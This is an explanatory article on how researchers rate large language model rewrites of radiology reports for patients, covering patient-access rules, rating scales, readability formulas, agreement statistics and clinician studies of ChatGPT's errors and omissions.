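# Rating AI-rewritten radiology reports for patients: scales, methods and findings

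## Why patients are given AI rewrites of radiology reports, and what raters judge

A radiology report describes what a medical scan, such as an X-ray, CT or MRI, shows. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading these images, writes it for the clinician who ordered the scan. Patients can now read the report too, but much of the text assumes a medical education. Researchers have therefore begun using large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write text in response to instructions, to rewrite reports in plain language for patients. Doctors or members of the public then rate the rewrites. In *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found 38 studies of this kind.

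Here, "original report" means the radiologist's text, and "rewrite" means the model's plain-language version of it. Most ratings of rewrites are favourable, but "rating" covers several measurements, and a rewrite can score well on most of them even if it leaves out the one sentence the patient needed.

### What the original report contains

In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025) set out what belongs in a report. The clinical details record why the referrer asked for the scan and what question they want answered. Some technical detail about the scan may follow if it helps the reader interpret the result. The findings list what the radiologist saw, including things nobody was looking for (incidental findings). The conclusion, which many radiologists call the impression, briefly answers the referrer's question,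 with a ranked list of possible diagnoses if the answer is uncertain. It should also include any recommendations, such as a repeat scan or a different test. Short reports, such as those for plain X-rays, may have no separate conclusion.

Radiologists write all of this for another clinician. The College asks them to tailor the conclusion to the named referrer and explain technical terms where that reader needs it. It also defends technical vocabulary in the findings, because specialists can use it to see why the conclusion follows. That's reasonable, because "no mediastinal lymphadenopathy" is quick and exact if you know what it means. Patients have a different question, which Morris Panner, president of the imaging software company Intelerad, put as "Am I OK?" in Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026).

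Radiologists could, to some extent, write reports that suit both the referrer and the patient. In the Radiological Society of North America's *Radiology Adjusts to The 21st Century Cures Act*, Mayo Clinic radiologist Nelly Tan suggests adding "likely cyst" to a phrase like "low density subcentimeter lesion in the liver". But Alabed and colleagues warn that a radiologist writing with the patient in mind might leave out a minor finding to avoid queries, or hint at cancer by recommending a specialist team meeting when the referrer needs to see the word "cancer". With a separate rewrite for the patient, the original can stay as technical and blunt as the referrer needs.

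### Why patients read reports, often before their doctor calls

In the United States, the main cause is the 21st Century Cures Act's rule against "information blocking", meaning practices that interfere with access to electronic health information. The rule took effect on 5 April 2021. Under the US government's published answers on the rule, *FAQ Topics* (2021), providers need not send results unprompted, but they must respond promptly once a patient asks. Under a companion entry, *FAQ Topics* (2021), holding results back until the doctor has reviewed them or phoned the patient, as many hospitals used to do, is likely to be interference however short the delay. The entry uses laboratory results as its example.

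Pollock, Petty and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Access of Their Radiology Reports Before and After Implementation*, studied about 1.19 million outpatient examinations from 2021 and 2022 at one large health system, which dropped its 36-hour hold on reports in January 2022. Patients opened 18.5% of reports before the ordering provider did while the hold was in place, and 44.0% after it ended. The median time from a finished report to the patient's first look fell from 45 hours to 5.5 hours. The share of reports that patients opened at all rose only slightly, from 77.5% to 80.4%, so the policy mostly changed who read the reports first. Pollock, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *Inpatient and Outpatient Radiology Report Access After the 21st Century Cures Act*, found that among Mayo Clinic patients who opened a report within a day of its release, outpatients took a median of 1.1 hours.

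National figures come from a 2024 government survey of US adults. Among people who had been offered online access to their records and had had a medical test in the past year, 68.6% saw results before hearing from a clinician, according to the study abstract in Rutgers Bloustein School's *Lindenfeld et al. Find Most Patients View Test Results Before the Doctor* (2026). Richwine, Steitz and Everson (2026), in *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*, used the same survey but different denominators. They found 58% among everyone with recent results and 76% among those who had used a patient portal, the website or app where a health system posts records. All three figures cover blood tests as well as scans. They are also a looser measure than the 44%, because they can include patients whose doctor had read the result but not yet called.

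Patients seem to want their results immediately. Pollock, Tariq and colleagues cite a survey of 8,139 US patients in which 95.7% preferred to get results as soon as they were available, even if their doctor had not reviewed them. Clinicians are less sure. In a letter reported by TechTarget, the president of the trade group AMGA asked federal regulators to stop counting a delay of a few hours as interference. California requires a hold on reports of new or recurrent cancer so that the referring clinician has time to phone the patient.

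Britain has moved more slowly. Patients there have a legal right to their records under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and many can read their reports in the NHS App. But NHS England's *Guidance on patient digital notification of diagnostic imaging reports* recommends automatic release four weeks after the radiologist has verified the report. The interval gives the referrer time to act on the result and talk to the patient, and the automatic release is a failsafe in case nobody does. Hospitals that already release reports sooner can continue to do so.

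In the European Union, the GDPR also gives patients a right of access, but hospitals need not grant it immediately, according to the recitals in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)197*. The European Patients' Forum says a newer law, the European Health Data Space, will give patients free electronic access as soon as a provider records the data. Patients can use the new rights for medical imaging from 26 March 2031 (European Commission, *Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space*, 2026).

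Of the Americans who looked at their results first, 66% said in the survey that they understood them "well" or "very well". By comparison, 89% said that their clinicians usually or always explained things clearly during a visit. José Pagán, who co-wrote the study behind the 68.6% figure, argues in Medical Economics' *Most patients view test results before hearing from a physician* (2026) that portal developers should consider using AI to summarise results in plain language.

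### How a model produces a rewrite

Radiologists could write the plain version themselves, but Alabed and colleagues think workload rules that out in most settings. An LLM can write one in seconds. It generates the text piece by piece, based on the original report, a prompt containing the instructions, and what it has written so far. For this task it isn't given the scan, so it can't catch anything the radiologist missed.

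The prompt can be very short. Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, used this one with ChatGPT 5.2:

> Can you explain this radiology report in simple terms?

They wanted wording that a patient might use, so they had ChatGPT generate typical questions and then had ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rank them by how often users ask them. Both models ranked this question first. The researchers were rightly careful not to treat the ranking as evidence about real patients, since it was a chatbot's guess rather than a count of what users ask.

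The prompt calls for simplicity but does not specify what the rewrite must keep. Other researchers write longer prompts that set a target reading level or list sections to keep, but the procedure still does not guarantee that every finding in the original appears in the rewrite. The model typically replaces technical words with everyday ones and adds definitions, explanations and analogies. Alabed and colleagues note that this often makes rewrites longer than the originals, even though they are easier to read.

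How a rewrite reaches the patient depends on whether the hospital or the patient requested it. Naidu, Muthyala and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication*, recommend that a clinician check the model's draft against the original report before the patient sees it. This takes clinicians' time, which is already scarce, and Alabed and colleagues doubt that most departments could spare it. Patients can also use a chatbot without involving the hospital. Panner entered the report of his own scan into one and got the reply that he was probably fine but might want to ask a doctor a question or two. None of the 38 studies looked at patients doing this with their own reports.

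### An invented example: one nodule, two rewrites

The three texts below are invented. They concern a nodule, a small rounded spot in the lung, on a CT scan of the chest. This is the original report:

> There is a 6 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe. No mediastinal lymphadenopathy or pleural effusion. Follow-up chest CT in 6 to 12 months is recommended.

A faithful rewrite might read:

> The scan found a small spot, about 6 millimetres across, in the upper part of your right lung. The lymph nodes in the middle of your chest are not enlarged, and there is no fluid around your lungs. You should have another CT scan of your chest in 6 to 12 months to check whether the spot has changed.

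And here is a reassuring rewrite, equally clear, which drops the follow-up scan:

> The scan showed a small spot, about 6 millimetres across, in the upper part of your right lung. The lymph nodes in the middle of your chest are not enlarged, and there is no fluid around your lungs. Small spots like this are common, and most turn out to be harmless.

Every sentence in the reassuring rewrite is true, but a patient who relies on it will not know to expect another scan. Doctors use the repeat scan to check whether a nodule is growing, which is one of the main signs that it may be cancer.

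### Five things that studies measure

Studies of rewrites measure five things, and they differ in whether anyone has to look at the original report to produce the score.

| Measurement | Where the score comes from | Role of the original report |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | A formula based on sentence and word length, with no reader | None |
| Perceived comprehensibility | Readers say how well they understand the text | None |
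| Tested comprehension | Readers answer questions about the content | A source for the questions, if the researchers use it |
| Preference | Readers pick one of two versions | Often one of the two options |
| Accuracy and harm | Raters, usually clinicians, check the rewrite for errors and omissions | The standard of comparison |

The reassuring rewrite would score slightly better on readability than the faithful one, because its last sentence is shorter and its words are simpler. Readability formulas can't detect a missing recommendation. Alabed and colleagues add that abbreviations, numbers and odd punctuation make these scores unstable on radiology reports in particular, and that the scores don't necessarily measure comprehension.

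Perceived comprehensibility would be high as well. Readers would find no hard words and report understanding all of the text, since a missing sentence can't confuse them. The 66% of Americans who said they understood their results well were also reporting perceived understanding, and nobody checked whether they were right. Alabed and colleagues warn that perceived and actual understanding do not always match.

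Tested comprehension is a more reliable measure, though it depends on the questions. Alarifi and colleagues wrote a quiz on the content of one brain MRI report and scored readers out of seven. If a similar quiz about the nodule asked only where the spot is, how big it is and whether there is fluid around the lungs, readers of the reassuring rewrite would get full marks. If it also asked what should happen next and when, they would fail that item, while readers of the faithful version would pass. So a test can expose the omission if its author works from the original report and thinks to ask about follow-up, but not if the author draws the questions from the rewrite.

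A lay reader choosing between the original report and the reassuring rewrite may well prefer the rewrite. Between the two rewrites, some readers would probably prefer the one that says most spots are harmless. A careful reader comparing them side by side might notice that only one mentions another scan, which is easy in a three-sentence report but much harder in a full page of findings. Researchers also use "prefer" loosely. Alabed and colleagues write that lay raters "preferred" the rewrites, but they pooled scores for how understandable each text seemed, and a reader can find a text easier to understand without choosing to receive it.

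Raters can reliably catch the problem with the reassuring rewrite only by comparing it with the original report, and even then the result depends on what they are asked. A clinician asked whether the statements are correct could give it top marks, since they are. The omission shows up when raters are asked about harm or about completeness (whether the rewrite keeps all the relevant findings and advice). Raters must also judge how much harm would follow, which depends partly on the referrer, who still has the original report and, under the British guidance, is responsible for acting on it and telling the patient. If the referrer does that, the patient gets the scan anyway. If the referrer misses the report, the patient is the last person who could notice, and the rewrite has given them no reason to ask.

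## The scales and scores used

Researchers mostly collect these judgements with a Likert scale. Raters read a statement and mark how strongly they agree with it, usually from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Researchers mostly write their own statements, so the wording differs from study to study.

### Lay readers' ratings

The simplest instrument is a single sentence. In *Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 makes cardiovascular magnetic resonance reports easy to understand*, Salam, Kravchenko and colleagues (2024) gave 13 lay readers a set of heart MRI reports and their rewrites, and asked them to rate the statement "I fully understand the report" without looking up any terms. Because the statement says "fully", someone who follows most of a report but gets stuck on one word should, strictly speaking, disagree. This probably pushes original reports towards the bottom of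 the scale.

Other researchers collect several separate ratings. In Anand, Ghersin and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, patients with anal fistulas (abnormal channels between the bowel and the skin) rated readability, comprehensibility, usefulness, trustworthiness and how likely they were to have follow-up questions. The researchers treat fewer questions as an improvement, which is debatable because a patient who learns she needs another CT scan may well have more questions than one who reads that small spots are usually harmless.

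Rating scales can also use words instead of numbers. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, Sunshine, Honce and colleagues (2025) gave patients answer options from "very confident" to "very unconfident" and calculated the share of responses in the top two categories. This "top-two-box" score is easy to read, but a text that leaves everyone somewhat confident gets the same 100% as one that leaves everyone very confident.

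In *Probing clarity* (Maroncelli, Rizzo and colleagues, 2024), a breast radiologist questioned five people without medical training about the message and recommendations of each rewrite. She or he then graded their understanding as 1 ("excellent"), 2 ("good"), 3 ("fair"), 4 ("adequate") or 5 ("poor"), though it isn't obvious that "fair" is better than "adequate". This is arguably better evidence than readers' own ratings, which the study didn't use, but there was only one examiner, who had also chosen the original reports.

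A single odd answer matters less when a scale has several items on one theme. Horr, Walther and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*, built four scales of three items each and scored each scale as the mean of its items. The last column gives Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how strongly the items in a scale correlate with each other.

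| Scale | What the three items cover | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | Overall understanding; comprehensible terms; clear, logical structure | 0.939 |
| Tone and trust | Empathy and respect; professionalism and trustworthiness; uncertainty after reading | 0.771 |
| Usability | Layout; finding key information quickly; helpful headings | 0.926 |
| Overall impression | Feeling adequately informed; wanting similar reports in future; overall usefulness and comprehensibility | 0.970 |

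For the item on whether the text left readers uncertain, a higher rating is worse, so the researchers subtract it from 6 before averaging, which turns a 5 into a 1. The combined "tone and trust" score doesn't show how far readers trusted the content, because polite wording, a professional look or an absence of doubt could each raise it.

Horr and colleagues wrote these scales for their own study, as most researchers in this field do. They checked that the items were consistent with one another, but they did not validate the scales by showing that each one measures what it is named for. To validate a clarity scale, researchers might check whether people who give high ratings also answer questions about the text correctly. To measure anxiety, Alarifi and colleagues instead adapted items on health worry, restlessness and pain from three established instruments and reworded them to refer to the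 radiology report. The evidence that the full instruments are valid doesn't automatically apply to three reworded items. Alabed and colleagues want the field to agree on standard measures, partly because results from scales written for single studies are hard to compare.

### Clinicians' ratings of accuracy, completeness and harm

Clinicians who rate a rewrite usually have the original report beside it. *ChatGPT Makes Medicine Easy to Swallow* (Jeblick, Schachtner and colleagues, 2022) contains an early set of items for clinicians, which 15 radiologists used to rate rewrites by the first public version of ChatGPT. Its accuracy item was "The simplified radiological report is factually correct." Maroncelli and colleagues' version covers only whether the rewrite's conclusions are correct, so even a strict rater could give full marks to a text with a wrong detail in the findings.

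Small differences in wording matter more for completeness. Jeblick and colleagues' radiologists judged whether the rewrite included "relevant medical information for the patient", and Maroncelli and colleagues' whether it contained "all the important medical information". Salam and colleagues measured completeness of "relevant findings". The reassuring nodule rewrite keeps every finding and drops only the recommendation. A radiologist who took "findings" literally could call it complete, but could hardly say it contained "all the important medical information".

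After each rating, the radiologists in Jeblick and colleagues' study had to highlight the incorrect passages, list the missing information or write down the harmful conclusions a patient might draw. Sunshine and colleagues had radiologists report separately whether a rewrite overemphasised minor findings or underemphasised significant ones, since an accuracy item can miss both problems.

Items on harm run in opposite directions, and anyone comparing studies has to check each one:

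| Study | What raters judge | Best possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Jeblick and colleagues | The rewrite leads patients to wrong conclusions that might harm them | Strongly disagree |
| Maroncelli and colleagues | Much the same statement, with 1 for "strongly agree" | 5 |
| Salam and colleagues | The rewrite has no potentially harmful conclusion | 5 |
| Sunshine and colleagues | The rewrite could lead patients to incorrect conclusions | "Definitely not" |
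| Anand and colleagues | How severe the harm from an invented or wrong statement could be | None |

Maroncelli and colleagues' numbering is the easiest to misread because 1 means strong agreement on every item. Their radiologists' median of 2 for accuracy is therefore a good result, and so is their median of 5 for harm, which means they disagreed that the text could cause harm. On Salam and colleagues' scale, a 2 for accuracy would be a poor result. Alabed and colleagues pooled harm ratings as agreement that there was *no* potential for harm, so a reviewer has to reverse the scores from any study that words or numbers its harm item the other way.

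Severity ratings depend on assumptions about what happens after an error. Anand and colleagues' clinicians used health-service categories that run from no harm to death. They rated no error worse than mild because they expected clinicians to verify a rewrite before acting on it. The ratings therefore reflect hospital checks as well as the text, and they wouldn't apply to a patient using a chatbot at home.

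Bozer and Pekçevik (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models in Explaining Radiology Reports*, rated correctness and several features of the wording on scales from 0 to 2. On their anxiety scale, where 0 is best, a warning such as "Consult your physician immediately" counts as anxiety-provoking. On their patient-guidance scale, advice to see a doctor earns points. The same sentence can therefore improve a rewrite's guidance score and worsen its anxiety score, even when the scan shows something urgent and the warning is appropriate.

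A few studies also rate "releasability", meaning whether the clinician considers the rewrite suitable to release to a patient. Alabed and colleagues could pool these ratings from only three studies. Releasability is an overall verdict, so a low score doesn't show what is wrong with the rewrite. But it is the closest measure to the decision a hospital has to make. A clinician can agree that every sentence is correct and still refuse to release the text.

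### PEMAT-U: a checklist for patient leaflets

One instrument, the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT) from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), does have a validation history. According to AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?*, its developers refined it over four rounds of reliability testing with untrained raters and compared it with consumer testing and readability scores. However, they designed it for education materials such as leaflets, which describe a condition in general, rather than for rewritten reports of one person's scan.

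PEMAT-U is the part that covers understandability. For printed material it has 17 items, and raters mark each with 1 for "agree" or 0 for "disagree". They include "The material uses common, everyday language", "The material uses the active voice" and "The material presents information in a logical sequence". Others cover defined medical terms, clear numbers, short sections, headings, a summary and pictures. AHRQ's instructions set the bar for agreement at a feature that is present nearly all the time, at least 80%. Some items allow "not applicable", and these drop out of the calculation:

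> PEMAT-U score = points ÷ number of items that apply × 100

AHRQ's own example is a leaflet with 12 points on 15 applicable items, which gives 80%.

The faithful nodule rewrite is so short that the items on sections, headings and a summary don't apply. Four more don't apply because it has no pictures or tables, which leaves ten. A fair-minded rater might give it seven points, for purpose, focus, everyday language, active voice, numbers, absence of calculations and logical order. It would lose one point for not defining "lymph nodes", one for having no bullets or bold type, and one because a drawing of the lungs would help. It would therefore score 70%. The reassuring rewrite would gain and lose the same points.

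PEMAT's developers set the pass threshold at 70%, but *Decision Support Tools for Coronary Artery Calcium Scoring*, a review of patient materials on heart scans, points out that this figure has no empirical basis. The review counts a score of exactly 70% as a fail, whereas *Web-Based Patient Educational Material on Osteosarcoma*, which uses PEMAT on cancer websites, counts it as a pass.

How raters handle inapplicable items also changes the percentage. Bozer and Pekçevik divided every total by 16, although they describe the chatbots' answers as text-only. Under AHRQ's rules, no more than 13 items apply to text without pictures or tables. ChatGPT's average of 89.58% is about 14.3 points out of 16, so the raters seem to have given some credit for visual aids that weren't there. Readers can still use the percentages to rank the three chatbots, but comparing the percentages with PEMAT scores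 from other studies is risky.

The second part of PEMAT covers actionability. Its first item is whether "the material clearly identifies at least one action the user can take", which the faithful rewrite passes and the reassuring one fails. Bozer and Pekçevik left this part out because they considered it unsuited to chatbot answers. That seems a pity for radiology reports, since the action is often what the patient most needs to know. Even with this part included, though, raters can't check a rewrite against the original report, because AHRQ tells them to judge only what is in the material.

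### Choosing between two versions

In a forced-choice task, readers see two texts and pick one. Magni, Pavan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, labelled the original and the rewrite "Report A" and "Report B", randomised their order and did not tell patients which was which. Patients rated each from 1 ("very low") to 5 ("very high") for simplicity, comprehensibility and empathy, and then chose the report they preferred. A choice avoids the problem that one person may give a 4 where another with the same opinion gives a 5. But it doesn't record how strong the preference is, so a reader who slightly prefers the rewrite counts the same as one who found the original unreadable.

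The wording of preference questions also matters. Magni and colleagues asked physicians, who knew the origin of each text, which version they preferred themselves and which was better for patients. The physicians mostly chose the original for themselves and the rewrite for patients. Sunshine and colleagues let patients choose both versions together, and patients did so in most responses. A two-way choice would have counted those patients as preferring one text over the other.

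### Readability formulas

Two formulas dominate. Both measure word length in syllables:

> Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)
>
> Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A higher Reading Ease score means easier text, and 60 to 70 is a common target for the general public. Grade Level estimates the US school grade a reader needs, so a lower score means easier text. The two names are easy to confuse. Anand and colleagues describe a rise from 26 to 66 in the "Flesch-Kincaid" score as an improvement, which only makes sense if the score is Reading Ease. They also report a fall in "FK Grade" from 14.1 to 7.9, which is also an improvement.

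Here are the scores for the nodule texts, counting numbers and abbreviations as people say them aloud ("six millimetre", "see-tee"):

| Text | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Reading Ease | Grade Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | 28 | 3 | 52 | 40.2 | 10.0 |
| Faithful rewrite | 59 | 3 | 73 | 82.2 | 6.7 |
| Reassuring rewrite | 51 | 3 | 63 | 85.1 | 5.6 |

The original's Grade Level is 0.39 × 9.33 + 11.8 × 1.857 − 15.59, or about 10.0. The faithful rewrite's is 0.39 × 19.67 + 11.8 × 1.237 − 15.59, or about 6.7. The rewrite's sentences are twice as long, which adds four grades, but its shorter words take off more than seven. Leaving out the mention of the follow-up scan lowers the score by another full grade.

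These figures depend on how the program counts syllables and sentences. A program that counts "mm" and "CT" as one syllable each gives the original a grade of 8.3 instead of 10.0. Radiologists often write findings as a list without full stops, and if the program treats the whole report as one sentence, the grade rises to 17.2. Fragments such as "No mediastinal lymphadenopathy or pleural effusion" lower the grade because they count as short sentences. Depending on these choices, the faithful rewrite improves on the original by less than two grades or by more than ten, even though the wording of both texts is unchanged.

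Abbreviations can make a text harder to understand while improving its score. Some radiologists shorten "lymphadenopathy" to "LAD". A program would probably count that as one syllable, which would lower the original's grade from 10.0 to 7.9. Few patients would know what LAD meant, and one who looked it up might find the left anterior descending artery, a heart vessel with the same abbreviation.

Readability scores also depend on the formula. Sunshine and colleagues' rewrites averaged grade 7.2 on Flesch-Kincaid, 10.3 on the Gunning Fog Index, which counts words of three or more syllables, and 10.4 on SMOG. They improved on the originals by 5.3 grades on Flesch-Kincaid but only 2.3 on SMOG. Proff, Salam and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models*, used a version of Reading Ease adapted for German, whose scores aren't directly comparable with English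 ones. The scored text can also differ from the text that readers saw. Before computing readability, Salam and colleagues removed passages that the rewrites quoted from the originals, but they left them in for the raters.

Even a stable readability score would not measure understanding. Shuffling the words inside each sentence of the faithful rewrite leaves its grade at 6.7, as does changing "right lung" to "left lung". *Evaluating Online and Offline Health Information*, a plan for a review of PEMAT studies, describes a framework in which a person reads a text to the end, builds a coherent understanding of it and then responds. Readability formulas relate only to the first step. Their scores don't reliably match readers' opinions either. Proff and colleagues compared rewrites by three models and found no significant difference in Reading Ease, with averages of 44 to 46, yet lay readers rated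 one model's rewrites as clearly less understandable than the other two's.

### Do the items and the raters agree?

Cronbach's alpha measures whether the items in a scale rise and fall together. For a scale of *k* items:

> alpha = *k* ÷ (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

If readers who rate one item high also rate the others high, total scores have a much larger variance, or spread, than the separate items, and alpha approaches 1. If the items are unrelated, alpha is near 0. Horr and colleagues follow the common practice of calling 0.70 acceptable and 0.90 excellent.

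Horr and colleagues' "overall impression" scale had an alpha of 0.970. For three items with similar spreads, that implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between items, so readers hardly distinguished between, for example, feeling informed by a report and wanting more like it. The alpha is probably inflated, because it was apparently calculated for all participants together, although half had read the original and half the rewrite. If one text gets high marks on everything and the other gets low marks, the items will correlate even if readers of the same text answer them quite differently.

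Maroncelli and colleagues instead calculated alpha by treating the five radiologists as items, and got 0.863 for accuracy. This suggests that the radiologists tended to rank the cases similarly, but alpha would not reveal a radiologist who always scored a point lower than the rest. Each radiologist also saw a different rewrite of the same original, so the figure reflects differences between the texts as well as between the raters.

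The usual statistics for agreement between raters are Cohen's kappa and the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. For example, if two clinicians each judge 100 rewrites and each call 95 safe and 5 unsafe, they might agree on 94 of them. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would have agreed on about 90.5 on average, because nearly all the labels are "safe". Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. Most researchers would call that only fair, despite the 94% agreement. On a 1-to-5 scale, plain kappa also counts all disagreements equally, whether the two ratings are 4 and 5 or 1 and 5. Weighted versions count larger disagreements more heavily.

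The ICC is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the texts. It too can be low despite close agreement when nearly all ratings are identical. Salam and colleagues' two radiologists strongly agreed that the rewrite was factually correct in 113 of 120 ratings, but their ICC for correctness was only 0.55, because the few faults they found were often in different rewrites. For potential harm the ICC was 0.93, presumably because both marked down the same few texts.

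Those ICCs describe the average of two radiologists' ratings, which is more reliable than either radiologist's ratings alone. For a single radiologist, the 0.55 falls to about 0.38, which Salam and colleagues' labels would class as "fair" rather than "moderate". The single-radiologist figure is more relevant to hospitals that have clinicians check rewrites, because usually one person will do the checking.

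Proff and colleagues measured agreement between their lay readers with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for missing ratings, because each reader saw only some of the reports. They got 0.71. That figure probably covers originals and rewrites together and, if so, much of the agreement may be about the originals being hard. Many studies report no such figure, and Alabed and colleagues summarise agreement between assessors for only eight. Bozer and Pekçevik's two radiologists settled their scores by consensus, so there is no disagreement between them to measure.

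### Effect sizes and averages

A difference of one point means more if readers mostly agree than if their ratings are all over the scale. Cohen's *d* takes this into account by dividing the difference between two means by the standard deviation, the typical distance of a rating from its mean. In Horr and colleagues' trial, the rewrite averaged 4.00 for clarity with a standard deviation of 1.03, and the original 2.17 with a standard deviation of 1.01. The groups were the same size, so the combined standard deviation is the square root of (1.03² + 1.01²) ÷ 2, or 1.02:

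> *d* = (4.00 − 2.17) ÷ 1.02 ≈ 1.79

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If ratings followed a bell curve, a *d* of 1.79 would mean that a random reader of the rewrite gave a higher rating than a random reader of the original about 90% of the time. The rewrite in Alarifi and colleagues' trial raised quiz scores by a *d* of about 0.12, which works out at 53%, close to the 50% expected if the rewrite had no effect. The two trials used different reports and readers, so the contrast doesn't prove that rewrites improve perceived clarity more than real understanding, but it does show why a *d* for one shouldn't be used as a measure of the other.

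All these calculations treat ratings as measurements. Some statisticians object because Likert ratings are ordinal. A 4 is higher than a 3, but nobody knows whether the step between them is as big as the step from 1 to 2. The size of the steps can change which text has the higher average. Suppose everyone rates text A as 3, while half the readers rate text B as 2 and half as 5. Text B averages 3.5, which is higher than text A's 3. But if the difference between 3 and 5 is only half the difference between 2 and 3, a 5 is worth 3.5, and text B averages 2.75, which is lower than text A's 3.

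Those who average anyway reply that the mean of several items is closer to a true measurement than a single rating, and that the results rarely change in practice. These studies mostly support them. Horr and colleagues repeated their comparisons with the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the ratings, and all four differences held up. Salam and colleagues split the ratings into those below 3 and those of 3 or more as one of their checks. A two-point gap will appear with almost any method, but a gap of a tenth of a point, such as the one between the 4.4 and 4.3 that two of Proff and colleagues' models received, might not.

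Percentage improvements are harder to defend because they depend on the number the scale starts from. Alabed and colleagues report that lay people found rewrites 87% more understandable, based on average scores of 4.04 for the rewrites and 2.16 for the originals. But the scale could just as well run from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5. The same answers would then average 3.04 and 1.16, and the improvement would be 162%.

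### Floor and ceiling effects

Ratings can't go below 1 or above 5. When most of them cluster at the bottom, researchers call it a floor effect, and when they cluster at the top, a ceiling effect. Salam and colleagues' lay readers gave the original heart reports a median of 1 and a mean of 1.24. Ratings this low can't reliably distinguish a difficult report from an incomprehensible one. The floor also reduces the standard deviation, here to 0.51, which inflates *d*. Using the calculation above, and ignoring that the same people rated both versions, *d* for the difference between these originals and their rewrites is about 4.6.

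Rewrites are hard to tell apart near the top of a scale. The median rating for GPT-4o's rewrites in Proff and colleagues' study was 5, so at least half the ratings were at or near the maximum, leaving little or no room for a better text to score higher. Quiz scores have the same limit. In Alarifi and colleagues' trial, readers of the original already averaged 5.61 out of 7, so a rewrite could have raised the average by at most 1.39 points.

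## Clinicians rate accuracy, completeness and safety

Lay readers can judge whether a rewrite is clear, but judging whether it is faithful requires understanding the original report. Evidence on accuracy therefore comes mostly from small panels of radiologists who compare the two texts. They don't see the scan, so they rate a rewrite as correct even if it repeats a mistake in the original report.

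### The first ChatGPT studies

In *ChatGPT Makes Medicine Easy to Swallow*, Jeblick and colleagues used three fictitious reports written by a Munich radiologist: a knee MRI, a follow-up MRI of a brain tumour, and a CT of a patient whose cancer had spread. In December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they gave it each report 15 times with the prompt "Explain this medical report to a child using simple language", because its answer changes each time. Fifteen radiologists from their hospital then each rated one version of each report. Each of the 45 rewrites had only one rater, so the study can't show whether a second radiologist would have agreed.

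In Jeblick and colleagues' study, radiologists agreed or strongly agreed that 35 of the 45 rewrites were factually correct and that 41 included the relevant information. Their median answer on whether the rewrites could lead patients to harmful conclusions was "disagree" overall, but "neutral" for the brain MRI.

The radiologists' comments were less favourable than their ratings. When asked to mark mistakes, they highlighted incorrect passages in 23 rewrites, and listed missing information for 10 and potentially harmful conclusions for 16. Only ten correctness ratings were neutral or worse, so at least 13 rewrites had a mistake marked by the same radiologist who had agreed that the text was factually correct. The radiologists seem to have chosen "agree" for texts that were correct on the whole.

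Some of the mistakes changed the diagnosis. The brain report listed glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, as a differential diagnosis ("DD"), meaning a possible explanation. Some rewrites presented it as the final diagnosis, and one radiologist pointed out that damage from radiotherapy was still possible. In the same report a mass had almost doubled in size, but one rewrite described it as a "small, abnormal growth" that had got bigger. Another included an invented statement that the brain did not seem to be damaged.

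Rewrites of the cancer CT report both overstated and understated the disease. The original reported no new cancer in the lymph nodes, but one rewrite said "they might have cancer". Another ended by saying there was no evidence that the cancer had spread to other parts of the body, although the original described tumours in the lungs that had spread from elsewhere. That rewrite also described a goitre, an enlarged thyroid, as an infection. A patient would have had no way of spotting these errors, and ChatGPT never indicated that it might be wrong.

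In *Translating radiology reports into plain language using ChatGPT and GPT-4*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to translate real reports into plain language. The reports covered 62 lung cancer screening CTs and 76 brain MRIs that checked for tumours spread from elsewhere in the body. Two radiologists, with 21 and 8 years of experience, scored the rewrites from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) and counted omissions and errors. The average score was 4.27, with 4.65 for the chest reports and 3.96 for the brain reports. The radiologists found roughly one omission for every 12 rewrites and one error for every 15. The researchers don't report how closely the two radiologists agreed.

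In a much stricter check, they divided one chest CT report into 25 points, had ChatGPT rewrite it ten times and looked for every point in every rewrite. Across the rewrites, 55.2% of the points were complete, 24.8% were partial, 19.2% were missing and 0.8% were wrong. Each rewrite omitted nearly five points on average, about 50 times the rate the radiologists had recorded for chest reports.

The comparison is a little unfair, because one report can't represent 62 and the 25 points include details few patients would miss, such as the scan date. All ten rewrites kept the advice to return for screening in 12 months, but they also all left out the size and position of the five lung nodules. Nine didn't mention that there were no new nodules, which most patients would like to know. Without a checklist, radiologists who give an overall score probably overlook such omissions or consider them acceptable.

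Raters using a checklist can still make mistakes. The two "incorrect" points concerned a smoking history of "30 pk-yr", which ChatGPT turned into 30 years. Lyu and colleagues explain the abbreviation as 30 packs a year, but it normally means pack-years, the number of packs smoked per day multiplied by the number of years. Smoking a pack a day for 30 years would be 30 pack-years, so ChatGPT's version was inexact but closer than the researchers' explanation.

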